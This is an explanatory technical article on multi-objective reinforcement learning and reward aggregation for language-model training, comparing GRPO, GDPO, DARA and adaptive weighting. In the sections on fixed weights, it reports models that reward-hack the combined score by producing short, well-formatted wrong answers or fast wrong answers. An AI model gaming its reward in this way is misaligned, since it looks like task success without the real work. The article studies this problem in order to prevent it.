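The average returns are linear in d, so the utility is a concave function of d. Maximising it is therefore a convex optimisation problem, in which any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. With maximin, the problem becomes a linear programme, which existing solvers can handle efficiently. The guarantee applies when optimising over the frequencies but not over the parameters of a neural network, so a policy-gradient method can still get stuck at a suboptimal solution unless the network meets further conditions.

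Under ESR, even a small problem with no randomness can be hard. Fan and colleagues prove this for Nash welfare with the problem of dividing items among people. The agent sees the items one at a time and gives each to one person, whose reward is the value they place on it. The best policy produces the division with the highest Nash welfare. Finding that division is APX-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best result in every case. Even with 20 items and three people, there are about 3.5 billion possible divisions.

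The same task is easy under SER because the agent can give a person an item with 50% probability, which counts as half the item on average. Under ESR, the agent has to allocate whole items in each run. This hardness result covers the general problem, so particular cases can still be manageable. If there are few people and the values are small whole numbers, an agent can solve the task exactly by keeping a table of accrued rewards.

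Ganesh and Aggarwal's guarantee doesn't cover maximin, because its slope jumps when a different objective becomes the lowest. A designer can approximate it with a smooth function such as

−(1/k) × ln(exp(−kJ₁) + exp(−kJ₂))

With k = 10, this approximation is never more than 0.07 below the lower score. A larger k makes it more accurate, but its slope then changes more sharply, so the agent needs more data to estimate the slope.

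Another approach to maximin is to treat the weights as an opponent, since

min(J₁, …, Jₙ) = min over **w** of (w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ)

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. The agent improves the weighted sum while the opponent moves weight to the lowest objective. For the robot, this leads to the same switching between Fast and Careful as a Lagrange multiplier. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) analyses learning with changing weights and averages the error over all the policies produced during training. As with multipliers, a good average doesn't guarantee a good last policy. Kim and colleagues also mention work on maximin that rewards random behaviour in order to stabilise training.

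### How the cost grows with the number of objectives

For weighted sums, extra objectives are cheap. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, considers a designer who collects data from a simulator once and later wants a nearly best policy for any set of weights. With S states, A actions, m objectives and H = 1/(1 − γ), the number of samples required is, up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities,

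(SAH³ / ε²) × min(S, 1 + ln m)

Going from two objectives to 20 multiplies this by at most about 2.4. Beyond a certain point, further objectives do not increase it, because the data already describe how every state behaves.

The known results for Nash welfare look much worse. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies regret, the total utility an agent loses while it learns. For n objectives and runs of H steps, it proves that regret is at most about nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT), where T measures how long the agent learns, and that no algorithm can always do better than about n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT). Both bounds grow exponentially with n.

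Part of this growth may come from the scale on which welfare is measured. If the paper measures welfare by the product of the returns, and each return can be as large as H, welfare can be as large as Hⁿ. Dividing the upper bound by Hⁿ leaves nHS√(AT), which grows only in proportion to n. The bound also isn't directly comparable with Wang's result, because an agent that learns by acting can't choose which states to sample.

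### Recent benchmark results

In tests from 2025 and 2026, non-linear methods didn't always do better than weighted sums. Shah and Jeewa tested both weighted sums and Q-learning with the Chebyshev function. In the submarine task, the Chebyshev agents found three of the ten Pareto-optimal solutions, and the weighted-sum agents found two. In the task with three kinds of objects, the Chebyshev agents did worse, with a hypervolume of 49 compared with 71 for the weighted-sum agents. With both functions, agents sometimes found a good solution early in training and later lost it.

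The way these agents learn may explain part of the result. Their formula measures the distance between the ideal point and the estimated future reward, without adding the reward already collected. Halfway through a run, an agent therefore compares only the reward still to come with a target for the whole run. The tests don't show how well the Chebyshev function would do if the state included the reward already collected.

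Kim and colleagues also compared several methods on recorded data from their simulated four-legged robot, using the utility function that favours committing to one direction. These are the average utilities:

| Method | Utility |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, first direction only | 725 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 685 |
| Weighted sum, second direction only | 1,221 |
| FairDICE, an earlier method for SER | 682 |
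| AETDICE, their general method | 954 |
| Change-in-utility reward with a standard algorithm | 1,251 |

The simplest non-linear method did best, beating the researchers' own more general algorithm. But putting all the weight on the second direction came within 3% of the best result. A designer who knew which direction was easier could therefore have used an ordinary single-reward algorithm with little loss, whereas the non-linear method learned this from the data.

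## Combining rewards when training language models

Most developers of language models avoid the difficulties of non-linear utility functions by adding up the rewards. A training run is usually one answer to a prompt, and the answer gets several scores. A program might check whether the answer is correct, follows the required format and stays under a length limit, while a learned reward model rates how helpful it is. The developer fixes the weight of each score before training.

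Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, give a typical example for training a model to write programs:

reward = 0.05 × format + 0.05 × syntax + 0.05 × compiles + 0.25 × runs + 0.60 × passes all tests + 0.30 × similarity + 0.20 × speed

The similarity reward compares the program's structure with a reference solution, and the speed reward counts only if the program is correct. A program that fails a test scores at most 0.70, while a correct one scores at least 0.95, so the sum always ranks correct programs above those that fail a test.

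The model then learns from the sum, usually through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. GRPO gives answer j the advantage

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − μ) / σ

where rⱼ is the answer's summed reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sums in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer has the same sum, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because the group's average serves as the baseline, GRPO doesn't need a critic.

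### Different results, same advantage

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this formula can hide how much better one answer is than another. Suppose a group has two answers and there are two yes-or-no rewards. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the sums are (0, 1). Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are (−0.71, 0.71). If the second answer earns both rewards, the sums are (0, 2), but the mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages are still (−0.71, 0.71).

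Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the reward's weight and add them up.
3. Rescale the totals across all the prompts in the batch, so that extra rewards don't make the updates larger.

When the second answer earns both rewards, each reward contributes (−0.71, 0.71), so the total before the third step is (−1.41, 1.41). When it earns only one, the total is (−0.71, 0.71).

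A simpler fix is to keep the sum but not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are then (−0.5, 0.5) for one reward and (−1, 1) for both, the same ratio as with GDPO. Liu and colleagues object that this produces far fewer distinct advantages than GDPO when groups are larger or there are more rewards.

But extra distinctions are useful only if the developer cares about them. Someone who chose a sum presumably wants answers with equal sums to count equally, and GDPO can treat them differently. When every answer in the group has the same sum, GDPO can distinguish between them only if there are at least three rewards. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages in an example with two rewards, where three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one and (0, 0, 1) on the other. But the second reward is 1 minus the first, so the normalised values cancel and all the advantages are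 zero.

### Tests on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools. One reward, worth 0 or 1, depended on the answer's format, and another, from −3 to 3, depended on whether the model had called the right tools with the right inputs. Over five runs, the smaller model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its average share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the larger model, GDPO's accuracy was 1.7 points higher than GRPO's, and its share of correctly formatted answers was 0.6 points higher. When the researchers removed the division from GRPO, the smaller model's accuracy was 29.3%, but none of its answers had the correct format.

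The mathematics test rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, a difficult school competition:

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
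| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Both methods made the answers much shorter and lowered accuracy on this benchmark, though GDPO lowered it less. Across the five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO left fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in ten. GRPO was more accurate in four, so the abstract's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong.

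For programming, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with rewards based on the share of tests passed and on length. GDPO raised the pass rate on all four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 points. After they added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods had nearly equal pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer bugs.

Other researchers have found smaller gains or none. In the programming tests of Hu and colleagues, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* repeated the mathematics test and found that after 50 training steps, GRPO was more accurate than GDPO on all three models, by 0.8 to 1.4 points, though more of GRPO's answers were too long.

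### Why lower weights didn't change the priorities

In the mathematics test, the models learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, but their accuracy fell as they did. The obvious way to favor accuracy is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

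They explain that length is much easier to improve than correctness, so the model improves length first. GRPO adds to the problem because it can cancel the weight on the length reward. If every answer in a group is wrong, each answer's total reward is its length reward times the weight. The standard deviation that GRPO divides by contains the same weight, so a length weight of 0.25 gives exactly the same advantages as a weight of 1. GDPO keeps the weight in such a group, but in these tests it responded only slightly better than GRPO to changes in the weight.

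Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *LightningRL* when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for accuracy and speed. In groups with no correct answer, the speed reward dominated, and the model could earn reward by writing wrong answers faster. They normalised the rewards separately, as in GDPO, but also kept only prompts for which at least one answer was correct and the answers differed enough in speed.

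Liu and colleagues' remedy is a conditioned reward, which pays for the easy objective only once the hard one passes a threshold. Here the model gets the length reward only if its answer is also correct. With both weights at 1, the sums change as follows:

| Answer | Separate rewards | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
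| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

This is a different utility function, in which brevity has value only when the answer is correct, so the objectives are no longer additively independent. The new ranking also stays the same under any positive weights and any separate rescaling of the two rewards, because a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, and a short correct answer always earns more than a long correct one. With the original rewards, changing the weights or scales can rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

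With the conditioned reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of its answers were too long, and its accuracy on the other four benchmarks stayed the same or fell. Lowering the weight on length also began to produce steadily more overlong answers, as expected.

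*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from one project's training runs, also recommends rewarding secondary objectives only when the answer is correct. The project tried four variants of GDPO, and none beat its existing method. One run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the failures are only weak evidence against GDPO.

If the model rarely meets the condition, conditioning can leave it with too little to learn from, as may have happened in the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues. To avoid this, a developer can start with prompts that the model sometimes solves, or set a lower threshold when the hard reward gives partial credit.

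### When the sum rises and accuracy falls

A sum with fixed weights can also reward a model for getting worse at its main task. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average sum rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of a possible 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which gained about 0.70 for format and length together and lost only 0.17 for accuracy.

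Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking, because each reward measures what it should and the fault lies in how they are combined. A correct, short, well-formatted answer would still get the highest combined reward, but once most answers are wrong, the model rarely produces a correct one to learn from. They used groups of eight answers per problem. If every problem were equally hard, the share of groups with no correct answer would rise from about 9% to 47% as accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

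The shifting weights in their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, come from three factors, which it multiplies for each reward i:

- Shortfall: ln(1 + exp(5(m − mᵢ))), where mᵢ is the reward's recent average and m is the mean of these averages over all rewards. It is large for a reward that lags behind.
- Volatility: 1 + sᵢ/mᵢ, where sᵢ is the reward's recent standard deviation. It is large for an unstable reward.
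- Progress: ln(1 + exp(−5dᵢ)), where dᵢ is the latest change in the average. It is larger for a reward that has stalled or fallen.

The method then rescales the products so that the weights average 1. If format and length had equal averages at step 40, the shortfall factor alone would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the other two about 0.2 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer would then score 0.4 instead of 2, and a correct answer that failed on both format and length would score 2.6 instead of 1.

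The table adds the untrained model and an earlier adaptive method to the comparison of fixed and shifting weights. The earlier method, in the third row, gives more weight to the rewards that are improving fastest. The results are for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, and with these additions they show how much the conclusion depends on how one adds up the scores.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
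|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight on fast-improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights produces lower accuracy than no training. But fixed weights score higher than the new method on the equal-weight average of accuracy, format and length, which is the goal the developer originally wrote down, and the earlier adaptive method scores higher than both. Someone who splits the remaining weight equally between format and length would need to put more than 51% on accuracy to prefer the new method to fixed weights, and more than 73% to prefer it to the earlier adaptive method. Most people who want a mathematics model probably care that much about accuracy, in which case equal weights were the wrong utility function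 to begin with.

Expressing that preference through fixed weights was not enough, however. When Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy twice the weight of each other reward, it reached only 45.9%, compared with 60.2% when they built the same preference into the adaptive method. The training algorithm also mattered, so summing the rewards doesn't by itself explain the collapse to 37.5%. With the original equal weights, accuracy was 52.5% under GDPO and 54.3% under the actor-critic algorithm PPO.

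In their second task, models answered questions and cited sources. The adaptive method raised one model's correctness score from 38.4 with fixed weights to 43.7, and its citation score from 63.7 to 74.6. Any utility function that increases with both scores would therefore rank the adaptively trained version higher.

### Adaptive rules that disagree

Researchers have proposed several other ways to adjust the weights, some of which change them in opposite directions. *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to rewards that are improving reliably, on the theory that training is most effective there. The method measures the change in each reward's average, after subtracting a penalty for variability, and increases the weight exponentially with that gain. Compared with fixed equal weights, it raised the average over seven benchmarks from 48.5 to 50.0 for a 7-billion-parameter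 model and from 62.2 to 63.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model. It also changes the weight on different kinds of prompts, so the new reward weights may explain only part of the improvement.

*JudgePanel* (2026) sets a target for each reward and, after normalising the rewards as GDPO does, gives more weight to those further from their targets. It moves weight away from rewards on which nearly every answer scores the same. *STAGE* (2026) calculates separate weights for each answer. If an answer scores rᵢ on objective i, that objective's weight is proportional to exp(1 − rᵢ), so the weakest objective counts most. An answer that scores (0, 1) gets a combined reward of about 0.27, while one that scores (0.5, 0.5) gets 0.5. This utility function is non-linear and favours balance within each answer. Yuan and colleagues' method calculates one set of weights from recent averages, so at any given moment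 it compares all answers by the same weighted sum.

Weights based on averages resemble the policy-gradient method for scalarised expected returns, which uses the slopes of the utility function as weights. The shortfall factor has a similar effect to a utility function that favours balance between average scores. But the volatility and progress factors depend on how training has gone, so the same average scores can lead to different weights at different times, which cannot happen when the weights are the slopes of a fixed utility function of the averages. Lagrange multipliers also change during training, but the developer has at least stated the limit they enforce.

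*Make Sparse Rewards Count* adjusts for how often each reward distinguishes between answers. It calls a reward active in a group if it gives the answers different advantages. For a yes-or-no reward that a share p of answers earn, the probability that a group of G answers is active is

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With 16 answers, almost every group is active when p is 0.5, but only about 15% are when p is 0.99. After separate normalisation, the squared advantages in every active group add up to G − 1, whichever reward it is, which is why rarely active rewards still have less influence overall. To correct for this, Density-Aware Reward Aggregation (DARA) gives each reward the weight

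√(highest share of active groups / this reward's share)

up to a maximum of 5. A reward that is active in 15% of groups, when another is active in all of them, gets a weight of about 2.6.

With this correction, models learned the length limit much faster than with GDPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct took 59 steps instead of 111 to keep 99% of its training answers under the limit, and DeepSeek-R1-7B took 50 instead of 142. Weighting length more heavily does not fully account for the result, because on the smallest model a constant length weight of 5 also enforced the limit but gave accuracy about a point lower than the adaptive weights did.

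When almost all answers are short enough, DARA raises the weight on the length reward because that reward is seldom active, while Yuan and colleagues' method lowers the weight because the reward's average is already high. At most one of these adjustments can be right for a developer whose preferences haven't changed.

### Does normalising change the goal?

A developer might see normalisation as a technical detail that only makes training more stable. But even with a single reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes what GRPO maximises. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain the effect for answers that are simply right or wrong. Without the division, training maximises p, the chance of a correct answer, averaged over prompts. With the division and large groups, it maximises the average of

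2 arcsin(√p)

an objective that earlier researchers had derived. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) gives nearly the same function for GRPO and shows more generally that the choice of advantage determines the objective.

The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, so an extra percentage point on a very hard or very easy problem counts more than twice as much as one on a problem of medium difficulty. Suppose one model solves two problems 90% and 50% of the time, and another solves them 100% and 38% of the time. The first has higher average accuracy (70% against 69%), but the second scores higher on the arcsine objective (2.24 against 2.03). Bay and Yearick calculate that, on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, extremely easy or hard problems provide 13.9% of the training signal without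 the division and 24.7% with it.

When training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, the division also makes GRPO combine the reward with the original model's tendencies in a fundamentally different way from standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025, *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*).

With several rewards, GRPO at least preserves the developer's exchange rate within each group, because it divides the whole sum by one number. GDPO divides each reward by a different number. *BalCapRL* (2026), which uses this kind of normalisation to train models that describe images, proves that answers with equal sums can then get unequal advantages. The order can even reverse. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a short one 0.75, and a group of eight contains one long correct answer, three short correct ones and four short wrong ones:

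| Answer | Sum | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before batch rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Long and correct | 1.00 | −0.31 | −0.92 |
| Short and wrong | 0.75 | −0.81 | −0.67 |

The developer's sum ranks the long correct answer above the short wrong ones, but GDPO ranks it last. Seven of the eight answers are short, so the length reward has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it gives the one long answer a large negative length score. In a group with more long answers, the same answer could rank second. The weight of correctness relative to length therefore depends on the other answers in the group.

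The arcsine result extends to GDPO because GDPO normalises the advantages for each reward separately, then adds them up. For yes-or-no rewards and large groups, GDPO approximately maximises the weighted sum of 2 arcsin(√pₖ), averaged over prompts, where pₖ is the chance of earning reward k. Suppose the model solves each problem half the time and gives short answers 99% of the time, and both weights are 1. Raising the share of short answers by one percentage point then counts about five times as much as raising accuracy by one point. In groups of 16 the ratio is only about two, because most groups contain no long answer. DARA's extra weight of 2.6 would bring it back to about five.

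### The case for normalising anyway

Supporters can reply that developers seldom choose raw weights carefully enough that training should follow them exactly. In the experiment from *Two is better than one*, one reward dominated the unnormalised sum only because its values varied more. Normalising each reward lets the developer's weights control the mix, at least approximately. *STAGE* notes, however, that scores in the same numerical range may still not be comparable in meaning.

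Normalisation can also help a model reach the original goal faster. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that dividing by the standard deviation adapts the size of each update to the local shape of the problem. They prove that, under mild conditions, GRPO converges faster than the same method without the division. But *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the division reweights each prompt by a factor that depends on the current model, so the average update generally doesn't point in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

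One way to separate the two effects is to judge each method by the sum of rewards the developer wrote. In the tool-calling experiment, the model never learned the format without the division, although it got about as much correctness reward as with GDPO. GDPO therefore did better even by that sum, which supports the defence.

The mathematics results from *Make Sparse Rewards Count* are more mixed. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share of its answers within the length limit, and the sum of the two, which matches the equal weights used in training. One of the two versions of DARA applies the extra weight only to positive advantages.

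| Method | Accuracy, step 50 | Short enough | Sum | Accuracy, step 100 | Short enough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.1 | 91.9 | 154.1 | 63.0 | 99.3 | 162.3 |
| GDPO | 60.8 | 92.4 | 153.2 | 61.9 | 98.5 | 160.4 |
| DARA, positive advantages only | 60.3 | 95.6 | 155.9 | 62.2 | 99.8 | 161.9 |
| DARA, all advantages | 58.8 | 98.3 | 157.1 | 60.5 | 100.0 | 160.5 |

After 50 steps, both versions of DARA have a higher sum than GRPO, so the extra weight speeds up training towards the stated goal. After 100 steps, GRPO has the highest sum. The version of DARA that applies the weight to all advantages is then 0.7 points above GRPO on length compliance but 2.5 points below it on accuracy, which gives it a lower sum under the original weights. If normalising and reweighting only helped optimisation, this gap should close with enough training. It has narrowed, but these results come from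 a single model and don't show what would happen with more training.

A developer can get some of the benefit without changing the exchange rate. *CorrGRPO*, the method from the seven-reward programming example, keeps the developer's sum and divides it by a number based on how strongly the rewards correlate within the group of answers to a prompt. This number is the same for every answer in the group, so their ranking stays the same, but the weight of each prompt relative to the others can change. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four programming benchmarks, compared with 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO.

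Whichever method a developer uses, the training curve of a normalised or reweighted reward is a poor guide to progress, because its meaning keeps changing. It is safer to write down the utility function before training, apply it to the raw scores at each checkpoint, and plot every reward separately. In Yuan and colleagues' run, separate plots would have revealed the fall in accuracy within five steps, and shown that the fixed sum rose despite it.

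### What laboratories use

According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's training combines rule-based rewards for the outcome with length penalties and a reward for keeping to one language. Its developers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it biases training towards very easy and very hard questions. Leaving it out keeps the training objective closer to the sum of rewards the developers chose, but it makes the units of each reward matter more, as the format failure in the tool-calling test shows.

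Liu and colleagues developed GDPO at NVIDIA, and implementations are available for three training libraries, including NVIDIA's own. Researchers at the Chinese technology companies Meituan, Xiaohongshu and Kuaishou helped develop the adaptive methods of Yuan and colleagues, *SPARD* and *Make Sparse Rewards Count*. Their papers report experiments on small open models, which doesn't show that the companies use these methods in their products.

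The experiments comparing GRPO, GDPO and the adaptive methods used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the results do not clearly show what happens at larger sizes. In the programming tests by Hu, Jing and colleagues, GDPO did better than GRPO only at 7 billion parameters. Ge and Liang compared ways of normalising a single reward and found that the differences were no longer statistically significant at that size.
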